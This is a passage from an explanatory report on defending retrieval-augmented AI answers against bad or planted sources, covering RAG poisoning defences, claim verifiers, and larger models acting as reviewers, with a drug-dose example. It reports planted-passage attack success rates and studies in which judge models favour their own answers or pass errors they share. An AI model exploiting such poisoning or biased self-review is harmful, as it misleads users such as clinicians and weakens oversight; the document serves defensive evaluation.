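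Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one bad passage in ten. On questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, slightly more than ordinary RAG's 69%. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. They could not prove this for any of ordinary RAG's answers. RobustRAG cut the success rate of simulated attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

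The guarantee applies only when useful good passages outnumber bad ones. Hwang and colleagues found that RobustRAG's accuracy fell from 67.6% with one bad source in nine to 20.1% with seven, below the 25.3% the model scored without retrieval. Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody could answer correctly from the passages alone if most of them were bad. That is true for a reader who has only the text, but a reader can also check who published it. The nurse's search returned three pages giving 80 mg and only one, from the regulator, giving 20 mg. The guarantee does not apply there, but a pharmacist would have little trouble choosing the regulator's page.

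Two later systems compare the passages with each other. As Li and Chen describe them, ReliabilityRAG looks for a set of documents that don't contradict each other and answers from those, while TrustRAG groups similar documents and removes suspicious groups. In Li and Chen's tests on the MS MARCO dataset, ReliabilityRAG answered about 40% of questions correctly, compared with about 26% for ordinary RAG. However, if ReliabilityRAG chose the largest consistent set in the dose example, it would choose the three blogs.

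### Treating similarity as a warning

Kim and colleagues' filter, RAGDefender, takes the opposite approach and treats passages that are too similar as suspicious. Planted passages have to make the same false claim about the same question, so they tend to use similar language. On MS MARCO, planted passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 with each other, compared with 0.309 for ordinary ones. RAGDefender groups the retrieved passages and counts shared keywords to estimate how many were planted. It then removes that number, starting with the passages that most resemble the others.

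In a test where planted passages outnumbered ordinary ones four to one, Google's Gemini gave the attacker's answer 89% of the time without a defence, 69% with RobustRAG and 2% with RAGDefender. RAGDefender is a filter that needs no extra model calls, so it runs on an ordinary processor and is faster, averaging 0.77 seconds per question compared with 9.55 for RobustRAG. This makes it attractive for a small model on a clinic's own computer.

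Attackers could try to make their passages less alike. In one such test, RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate to 15%, from 97% without a defence. In another, where the attacker planted several groups of passages with different false answers, the attack succeeded 18% of the time. RAGDefender did much worse with one retrieval system, BlendedRAG, where attacks succeeded 62% of the time. It can also be inconsistent when the search returns more than ten passages, and it needs at least one good passage among those retrieved.

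The tests may hide a more basic weakness, because true passages had hardly any chance to resemble each other. For most questions, Kim and colleagues included only one passage with the right answer, along with four loosely related ones. On the web, correct information gets copied too. If ten hospitals reprinted the regulator's warning about tarvexin, a filter of this kind might remove all ten copies.

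In the dose example, the filter might remove the three blogs if they had copied each other closely. But the regulator's current and outdated pages probably share a template and nearly every sentence except the one with the limit. They could well be the most similar pair in the results, so the filter might remove the only page with the right answer.

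## Verification steps: checking each claim against evidence

Allowlists, reranking and filters act before the model writes its answer, so they cannot catch a mistake it makes while writing. For example, Gemini miscalculated a small-boat total from correct official figures. A verifier could catch an error like that because it compares the claims in a finished answer with evidence.

### Support and truth

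A document supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. A supported claim can be true or false, and so can an unsupported one. Suppose the clinic's software has retrieved the regulator's current page on tarvexin and the outdated one, and neither mentions the colour of the tablets.

| Claim in the answer | Do the pages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The daily limit in severe kidney disease is 20 mg | Yes, the current page | Yes |
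| The limit is 40 mg | Yes, the 2019 page | No |
| The limit is 30 mg | No | No |
| The tablets are white | No | Yes |

A perfect verifier would pass the first two claims, including a dangerous false one, and flag the other two, including a harmless true one.

Answers that are correct but not fully supported are common. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times on AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Of 1,609 Overviews answering short factual questions, about 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The gap is so wide partly because an Overview counted as correct if it got the requested fact right, but failed the support test if it made even one unsupported side remark. According to The Decoder's *Google's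 AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected, among other things, that people don't normally search for questions like these. Oumi sells tools for building verifiers like the one it used.

In health answers, support and accuracy may be almost unrelated. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,500 Overviews for questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. One model checked support and another applied the physicians' criteria. The correlation between an Overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest.

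Part of this result is unsurprising, because a support check covers only what is in the answer, and about 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for omissions. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that Google's model may write largely from memory and look for matching citations afterwards. If so, readers could learn little from the citations about where the answer came from.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

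A typical verification pipeline has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own.
2. Collect evidence for each claim, either from the documents the model already had or from a new search.
3. Classify the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or silent on it.
4. Keep the claim, revise it or withdraw it.

Suppose the clinic's model answers, "It's 40 mg a day for these patients, taken with food." The software should split this into "The maximum daily dose of tarvexin for an adult with severe kidney disease is 40 mg" and "Patients should take tarvexin with food." It has to take the drug's name and the type of patient from the nurse's question, because neither is in the answer.

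Three earlier systems developed these steps. FActScore (2023) split biographies written by language models into single facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. RARR (2023) searched for evidence and rewrote the parts of an answer that disagreed with it. SAFE (2024), from Google DeepMind, had a language model check each fact by sending queries to Google Search.

When a check finds no evidence for or against a claim, the right response depends on which sources were checked. If the model was supposed to write only from five documents and none of them mentions the claim, the model probably added it, and withdrawing it makes sense. If a new search finds nothing, the claim may still be true, since the search may have missed the right page.

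Revising a claim is riskier than withdrawing it. Suppose the model learned the correct limit of 20 mg in training, but the search returns only the outdated page, which gives 40 mg. The verifier will report a contradiction, and the revision step will replace the correct figure with the outdated one.

### How an inference model decides

Many verifiers use natural language inference (NLI) models. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither. In a verifier, the premise is a retrieved passage and the hypothesis is a claim from the answer. Developers train these models on large sets of human-labelled text pairs.

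Checking entailment with a natural language inference (NLI) model is a finer test than the similarity score used in retrieval. A good NLI model should find that a passage giving a limit of 40 mg entails the claim "The limit is 40 mg" and that a passage giving 20 mg does not.

With a single passage, the software can pass a claim if the entailment probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.6. With several passages, it needs a rule for combining the results. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, give an example. Their system searches Wikipedia for evidence on a claim, and a model with eight billion parameters proposes 16 verdicts, each from a different random selection of the retrieved passages. An NLI model then helps to score each verdict:

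score = 0.6*E* + 0.2*V* − 0.3 max(0, *C* − *E*) + 0.1*L* + 0.1*A* − 0.1(1 − *M*)

- *E* is the highest entailment probability that any passage gives the claim, and *C* is the highest contradiction probability.
- *V* is the average of the six highest entailment probabilities, which rewards support from several passages.
- *L* is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well the proposed verdict agrees with the NLI model's results.
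- *A* measures whether the verdict cites the passages that support the claim most strongly.
- *M* measures how closely the words and numbers in the claim match a passage.

The system answers "uncertain" if the score is below 0.55, or if a second, simpler model estimates that the verdict has less than a 0.60 probability of being right.

Such a formula can go wrong on the tarvexin documents. Suppose the software checks three possible limits against all six documents. Suppose also that a document that states a limit entails it with probability 0.95, while the others entail it with probability 0.02 and at least one of them contradicts it with probability 0.95. Finally, suppose each verdict gets full marks for *A* and *M* and half marks for *L*.

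| Claimed limit | Documents stating it | 0.6*E* | 0.2*V* | Other terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 1 | 0.570 | 0.035 | 0.150 | 0.755 |
| 40 mg | 1 | 0.570 | 0.035 | 0.150 | 0.755 |
| 80 mg | 3 | 0.570 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.817 |

All three limits pass the threshold of 0.55, although at most one can be right. The contradiction penalty is zero for each, because it applies only when the strongest contradiction is stronger than the strongest support. The 80 mg limit scores highest because of the three blogs that copied one another. Dixit and Pandey's second threshold might still stop some of these verdicts, but an operator adapting the formula for doses should probably flag any claim that a passage strongly contradicts, however much support it has.

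On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, the full system gave the right verdict 84.7% of the time. The same model with retrieval but only one proposed verdict was right 74.5% of the time. These figures need some caution because the paper gives two different results for its other main benchmark (99.8% and 97.5%) and labels several tables in its appendix as placeholders.

### Choosing the model that checks

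*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small answering model could check its own claims. The model first drafts an answer with citations, and a verifier discards every statement that the cited passages don't support. The model also answers the question from each useful passage separately, and the verifier checks those answers in the same way. Finally, the model combines the statements that pass into one answer.

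The comparison used 200 random questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Llama3-8B generated all the answers. Correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the generated answer. Citation F1 combines the share of statements that their citations support with the share of citations that contribute support.

| Verifier | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
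| Separate NLI model | 36.88 | 80.05 |
| Llama3-8B, the answering model itself | 35.75 | 73.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 37.04 | 79.22 |

Using the answering model as its own verifier lowered citation quality by seven points compared with an NLI model of similar size. Correctness fell by about one point, too small a difference to mean much on 200 questions. DeepSeek-R1 cost far more to run and did no better than the NLI model overall. The citation score seems to come from a method that uses NLI, so it may favour the NLI verifier somewhat.

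In another experiment, Qian and colleagues found that the NLI check improved citations but hardly affected correctness. When they removed the check and tested the system on ASQA's full set of 948 questions, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while correctness went from 41.63 to 41.59. The check also comes before the final rewrite, so any error the model introduces in that rewrite reaches the user unchecked.

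Dedicated verifiers can be very small. The usual benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims, each paired with a document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a system passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags. Guessing scores about 50%. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) listed a 9-billion-parameter verifier at 77.8% and a 27-billion-parameter one at 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models from different companies, also scored 79.5%. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter verifier of the same name, which writes a short explanation before each verdict.

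A clinic could easily run a verifier as small as ThinknCheck on its own computer, but the benchmark score may overstate its accuracy, because Rao and colleagues trained it on examples from that benchmark's development set. Its balanced accuracy on scientific claims was 64.7%. On claims that required arithmetic it was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance, so it would probably be a poor check on Gemini's subtraction. Its most common mistake on the general benchmark was to pass claims because they reused the document's words, so it may miss a wrong figure in an otherwise copied sentence.

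The larger systems have weak spots too. All seven systems in Hobbs and Hinson's comparison scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, a part of LLM-AggreFact that uses answers to questions specialists wrote in their own fields. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 claims from model-written answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The dose limit is the direct answer to the nurse's question, so an average score may overstate how well a verifier would protect her patient.

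### What "11% unsupported" means

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery reported in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (May 2026) that 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews (10,816 of 98,020) lacked support in the cited pages. About 58% of the 7,491 Overviews they could check contained at least one such claim.

The 11% is made up of claims that the cited pages failed to mention (7.0%), contradicted (2.7%) or disagreed about (1.4%). It isn't an error rate, because Xu and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. The figure is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

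Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for the same product a few months later. Their verifier found support for only 47% of the cited statements in health Overviews, or an estimated 57% after they corrected for its mistakes. Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of health claims. There are at least three likely reasons for the gap:

- **Questions.** Xu and colleagues used trending searches, while the HealthBench questions were longer and more complicated.
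- **Verifiers.** Agnoli and colleagues used an open model with eight billion parameters, which disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19, it rejected a statement that the people accepted. Xu and colleagues used a commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts and was too generous in the other two.
- **Size of the claims.** Xu and colleagues split each Overview into about 13 single facts, while Agnoli and colleagues divided theirs into about seven longer statements and could check only about half of those against a cited page. If every fact has an 89% chance of support and facts fail independently, a statement with three facts has only a 70% chance of full support, and one with five has a 56% chance.

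A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions, the verifier and the unit of counting.

Splitting an answer into claims also introduces errors. Xu and colleagues compared the claims their software had extracted from 100 Overviews with the original text. Only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, half of them because they made no sense on their own. But the software missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, including at least one in 62 of the 100 Overviews.

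A fact that the software misses never reaches the verifier. If the final answer contains only the claims that passed, the fact is lost, even if it was an important warning. If the software instead keeps the original text and deletes only flagged claims, the fact reaches the user unchecked. In that case, a verifier that catches 80% of the unsupported claims it receives would catch only about 67% of those in the answer, assuming missed facts are as likely as others to be unsupported.

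### The same documents or independent evidence

An operator can check an answer against the documents the model has already read or look for new evidence. Checking against the same documents catches claims the model invented or garbled, but it can't expose a false source because it assumes the documents are accurate.

Suppose an answering model produces 1,000 claims. The documents support 900 that are true, the model invented 50 that are false, and it copied another 50 false claims accurately from bad sources. A verifier checks every claim against the same documents and flags 80% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones. It flags 40 of the invented claims but only 2.5 of the copied ones, along with 45 true claims. Of the 912.5 claims that pass, 57.5 are false.

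The table compares this with three other cases. The "measured rates" come from two fast models that Hobbs and Hinson tested. Each model flagged about 67% of unsupported claims and 11% of supported ones.

| Verifier | Invented claims passed | Copied falsehoods passed | True claims passed | False share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Flags 80% and 5% | 10 | 47.5 | 855 | 6.3% |
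| Measured rates | 16.5 | 44.5 | 801 | 7.1% |
| Perfect | 0 | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |

Even a perfect verifier leaves 5.3% of the passed claims false, because falsehoods copied from bad sources have support. In the 80% example, bad sources account for half the falsehoods before the check and more than four in five afterwards. A reader who opens the citation for a copied falsehood will find that the page agrees with the answer.

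Only evidence independent of the original source can expose copied falsehoods. When Lily Ray's assistant described a Google update that never happened, a second blog would have seemed to confirm it. The wording of the search also matters. A search for "tarvexin 80 mg severe kidney disease" will tend to find pages that repeat the 80 mg figure, so a neutral query about the maximum dose is probably safer.

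Independent checking also depends heavily on what the search finds. Dixit and Pandey sorted 250 of their system's errors by hand, and failed retrieval was the most common cause. Usually the system had found passages about something else with a similar name, as could happen in a clinic with two drugs whose names differ by a letter. The system was most overconfident in its verdicts when retrieval had failed. On HoVer, a benchmark of claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, its accuracy was 61% with its own search and 73% when the researchers supplied the right documents.

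The benchmark scores make independent checking look better tested than it is. In normal use, Hobbs and Hinson's product searches the web and public records and gives some sources more weight than others. They switched these functions off for LLM-AggreFact because the benchmark supplies a document for every claim. Its leaderboard measures how well systems recognise whether a document supports a claim, so a system could top it without ever detecting that a source was wrong.

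### Delay

Checking claims against documents the software already has can be quick. In Dixit and Pandey's tests on a powerful Nvidia H100 processor, searching Wikipedia took about 0.03 seconds per claim and the NLI check took about 0.03 seconds per proposed verdict. But generating each verdict took 1.3 seconds, so the full system, which generated 16 verdicts, took almost 21 seconds per claim. An answer with 13 claims, the average for Xu and colleagues' Overviews, would take about four and a half minutes if the system checked them one after another. With only one search and one NLI check per claim, checking all 13 would take less than a second, plus the time to split the answer into claims. A live web search would be slower than searching a local copy of Wikipedia.

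Operators can save time by using a slower model only for doubtful claims, but many claims may be doubtful. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, two fast models settled a claim without the slower third model if both were highly confident that the document supported it. These verdicts were right 98.7% of the time but covered only 20% of the claims. It is faster to check only the claim that answers the question, such as the dose, and to leave background remarks unchecked or delete them.

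### The outdated dose limit

With the clinic's allowlist in place, the search returns the regulator's current page and its outdated 2019 page. If the model answers 40 mg and cites the 2019 page, a verifier that reads only the cited page should pass the claim. A more accurate verifier wouldn't help, because the page supports the figure.

Checking the figure against both retrieved pages would reveal the contradiction, but not which page is right. The software could then follow a rule, such as preferring the newer of two pages from the same publisher, or it could withhold the figure and show the nurse both pages with their dates.

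Adding a date to the claim could also help. A page from 2019 supports "The limit in 2019 was 40 mg", but it can't establish today's limit. Niwa and colleagues label every claim in their benchmark for a stated point in time. A small verifier may still fail to account for the date. Mistakes involving negation or time made up about a third of ThinknCheck's errors on scientific claims, so comparing the dates with ordinary code would be safer.

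The claim also has to include the patient's condition. The blogs' figure of 80 mg came from the limit for patients with healthy kidneys. If the splitting step shortened a claim to "The maximum daily dose of tarvexin is 80 mg", the regulator's current page, the best source available, might well support it, and the most dangerous figure would pass the check.

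## Review by a larger model

A larger model acting as a reviewer reads the question, the answer and the sources together, then passes, corrects or rejects the answer. It might be able to settle the conflict between the regulator's two pages, because it could use the fact that one page dates from 2019, that the other is newer and that the nurse asked about today's limit. A verifier like the one Qian and colleagues used only checks whether a passage entails a statement.

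Operators can also have a large model rate sources before anyone asks a question, so that the software can use the ratings as an allowlist or as weights. The model can also help with escalation by picking out answers that need a closer look from a stronger model or a person. A model may do one of these jobs well and another badly, because rating a source requires knowledge of its publisher, judging an answer requires knowledge of the subject, and escalation requires a good sense of which answers are likely to be wrong.

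### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer can only catch a mistake if its input contains something that reveals it.

| Input | What the reviewer could miss without it | In the dose example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An answer to a slightly different question | The limit for healthy kidneys, given for a patient with kidney disease |
| Whole answer | A false remark or lost warning that a list of extracted claims leaves out | A missing "ask a pharmacist first" |
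| Full passages | A condition stated outside the quoted sentence | A heading that says "normal kidney function" above the 80 mg figure |
| Addresses | Who published each page | Three blogs against one regulator |
| Dates | A claim that used to be true | The 2019 page |
| Rejected passages | A good page that a filter removed | The regulator's current page, removed as an outlier |

Rejected passages are easy to leave out of the reviewer's input, because the answering model never received them. If a filter has removed both of the regulator's pages, the reviewer receives only three blogs that agree and an answer that matches them.

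A larger reviewer may well defer to an official address too, since most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, including models with around 70 billion parameters, favoured government agencies. That would help against the blogs but not against the regulator's outdated page or a misprint on its current one, although a large model might know enough about similar drugs to doubt a limit ten times too high.

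### How well large models rate sources

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested language models' knowledge of publishers. The paper's 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model only a news site's domain name and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the site was unfamiliar. They did this for 7,523 sites and compared the scores with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

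They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with the experts'. Agreement between two models about a site is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Model size made little difference to accuracy. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.45, and the one with 405 billion reached 0.53.

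Within each company's range, larger models did decline more often to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones were more likely to rate a site they had misidentified or failed to recognise. Even so, five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, so a clinic that built its allowlist from their ratings would have judged a medical charity by the reputation of an animal-rights group.

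Later results look much better. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three open models to rate the credibility of 47 American and German outlets. The models' ratings had correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. But the outlets were well known enough to appear in public opinion surveys, and the models may have seen the expert ratings in training. One of the models, GPT-OSS 120B, named a rating organisation in 1.8% of its explanations. If a model is mostly repeating published ratings, an operator might as well use them directly.

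Ratings are most needed for sites that nobody has rated, and a model has to judge those by the site itself. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They did worse on the sites it considers reliable, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable.

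The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings. For unreliable sites, they often gave words like "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". For reliable ones, they gave "neutral tone" and "factual reporting", and two of the three models treated "local news" as a sign of reliability. These clues help identify crude misinformation, but they could also make a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon look reliable, because it presents itself as local news. A model would have to read the site's archive to find out that it had published 16 stories about one candidate.

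### Political skew

Yang and Menczer also compared 2,683 sites by the politics of their American audiences. Relative to the expert ratings, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more favourably than right-leaning ones. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant difference. Loru and colleagues similarly found that all three models they tested wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

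Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they agree with experts. Among the 27 American outlets in their study, the experts' credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and at −0.47 with Republicans'. A model that copied the experts perfectly would therefore look closer to Democrats. This is a good reason not to measure bias by comparing models with the public. But agreement with experts can't explain the skew Yang and Menczer found, because they measured how each model departed from the experts.

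They partly remedied this by telling the models to answer as a political independent, which made the ratings match the experts' better than the default instructions did. Asking for a Republican's or a Democrat's view usually pushed the ratings in that party's direction, so whoever writes the reviewer's prompt has some editorial power.

### How well large models judge answers

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge more often passes wrong answers or rejects right ones. *Judging the Judges* (2024) separates the two errors by assuming that a judge gives the correct verdict with some probability, and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with a second probability, called leniency. Llama2-70B had an estimated 0.66 probability of a correct verdict and a leniency of 0.99, so it would pass about 34% of wrong answers and reject almost no right ones. JudgeLM-7B, with estimates of 0.68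 and 0.19, would pass about 6% of wrong answers but reject 26% of right ones. Both models are old, but an operator should still measure both error rates, and might prefer the stricter judge for drug doses.

Leniency can be much greater when a judge has no correct answer to compare with. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. The smaller model's true score, measured on multiple-choice versions of the questions, was 41%. The same judge marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although that model's true score was higher, at 51%.

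Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble an accurate judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. They can't say that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

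Other researchers have studied the extreme case, in which a model judges its own answers. The model may give an answer a high mark because the answer is good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's marks with separate "gold" judgements of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this comparison isn't enough. A judge that got a question wrong may favour its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and it might favour another source's wrong answer just as much.

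To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how far the judge's preference fell. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained in larger models. On one set of open-ended requests, it was 11.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.9 for the 7B version, while the three smallest Qwen models showed none.

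A later medical study still found that every judge favoured its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

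Uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain this. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer near the middle on average, which would favour a weak model and penalise a strong one, but all eight judges favoured their own answers. Labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it slightly reduced the bias, so the judges weren't simply favouring their own names. They may have recognised a familiar style. They may also have rated an answer highly because it matched what they would have said, in which case a model with a wrong belief could give a wrong answer and then approve it. The study had no physicians' rankings to show which judges were right.

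Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when they answered unrelated questions. They recommend panels of judges from different model families. A clinic could reasonably start by choosing a reviewer from a different family than its small model.

### Errors that two models share

A reviewer can miss errors even if it has no bias towards the answering model. Where the documents don't settle a question, the reviewer relies on what it learned in training. Developers train most large models on similar text, so different models probably learn some of the same falsehoods. A reviewer that has learned the same falsehood as the answering model will approve it. If this happens often, a reviewer will catch fewer errors than its own test scores suggest.

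In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

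When the researchers used one model's answers to mark other models, models weaker than the marker scored too high because wrong answers that matched the marker's counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the marker had got wrong.

To estimate this damage roughly, suppose that a small model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, the reviewer alone would get 100 wrong, and the reviewer passes only answers that match its own.

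| Relation between the two models' errors | Both wrong | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | False share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions, same wrong answer 33% of the time | 30 | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |
| Unrelated questions, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 30 | 18 | 630 | 2.8% |
| Small model also misses every question the reviewer misses, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 100 | 60 | 700 | 7.9% |

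Without a reviewer, 30% of the answers would be false, so review is well worth having even in the last case. But an operator who assumed the models' errors were unrelated would expect 10 wrong answers to get past the reviewer when the true number was 60. Whether the models fail on the same questions matters more here than how often they give the same wrong answer.

A more capable reviewer may share mistakes with the model it checks. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. A more capable reviewer may still pass fewer wrong answers, because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

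Ali (2026) qualifies these findings in a later study, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, of which multiple-choice questions tend to be missed together across 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Two models that guess "C" when unsure will agree without sharing any false belief, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share false beliefs.

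*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities, so answer letters can't explain its results. After adjustments for extreme values, the average errors of any two models on the same questions correlated at about 0.65. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's usual error, so averaging them would not remove that error.

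Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured their agreement beyond what would be expected from wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models whose writing was most alike and 0.086 among the least alike.

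The researchers measured similarity by compressing pairs of responses with ordinary file-compression software, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and correcting for how often each character appeared. This measure was modestly associated with shared errors, but similarity in meaning did not predict them in the same way. An operator could use such a test to choose a reviewer, though nobody has shown that choosing this way improves review.

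Correcting for tempting answers makes sense in a study of why models fail together, but it discounts shared errors that matter to an operator. If every model is prone to the same misreading of the kidney limit, the reviewer will pass it, whatever the reason. A more direct test is to collect a few hundred wrong answers from the small model and count how many each candidate reviewer passes.

### Reading the same bad pages

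Two unrelated models can make the same mistake if they read the same false page. A reviewer that receives the passages the answering model used also receives any errors in them, along with a fluent answer that agrees with them. The reviewer's training offers little protection if the topic is new or obscure. For example, a model trained before 2026 could not have known who won a hot-dog contest that year, although a good reviewer might have found a claim about the winner odd.

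The reviewer must also weigh the pages correctly, and large models weigh them differently. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, while swapping the records hardly changed GPT-5.4's choices. Changing whether two reports came from independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. GPT-5.4 might therefore be better at discounting three blogs that copied one another, and GPT-6 Sol at preferring a regulator with a good record, if someone tells each model the relevant facts.

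An operator can make the reviewer less dependent on the original pages by letting it run its own search, using a neutral question instead of the answer's wording. The reviewer could then find the regulator's page after a filter had removed it. The new search needs the same restrictions as the first, or the reviewer may bring back pages that the allowlist excluded.

### What review costs

Suppose an answer from the small model costs 1 unit, a review by the large model costs 10, and a direct answer from the large model costs 12. Reviewing every answer then costs 11 units per question, only 8% less than having the large model answer directly.

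A review costs almost as much as a direct answer because both require reading the passages, which accounts for most of the expense. Providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. As an invented example, suppose the passages take up 5,000 tokens, an answer 400 and a verdict 90, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. In units of the price of one read token, a direct answer costs 5,000 + 5 × 400 = 7,000. A review, which also reads the answer, costs 5,400 + 5 × 90 = 5,850, or 84% as much. If the review also included 5,000 tokens of rejected passages, it would cost 10,850, far more than a direct answer. An operator can substitute its provider's current prices and its own typical lengths.

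Escalation is cheaper because the large model reads only some of the answers. If the software escalates 15% of them, the average cost is 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5. The number of errors caught depends on which answers the software escalates. The table assumes that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers it reads.

| Policy | Cost per question | Wrong answers the reviewer sees | Wrong answers left |
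|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Escalate 15% at random | 2.5 | 15 | 88 |
| Escalate 15%, including 60 of the wrong answers | 2.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Escalate 15%, including all the wrong answers | 2.5 | 100 | 20 |
| Review everything | 11 | 100 | 20 |

The small model's own confidence is probably a poor signal for deciding when to escalate to a larger one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test in which models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam problems without solving them. The models could identify the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success. Misleading text did the most damage in problems the model had rated easy. If small models react to web pages in the same way, a clear but false page would often lead to a wrong answer that the model would not escalate.

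Software can escalate an answer based on signals that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as when the retrieved pages give different figures, when a verifier flags the main claim, or when mistakes on the subject are dangerous. It would escalate the tarvexin question because the six documents give four different limits. A claim that appears on only one page produces no disagreement, so the software should also escalate answers that rest on a single source nobody has rated.

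### When the large model should answer instead

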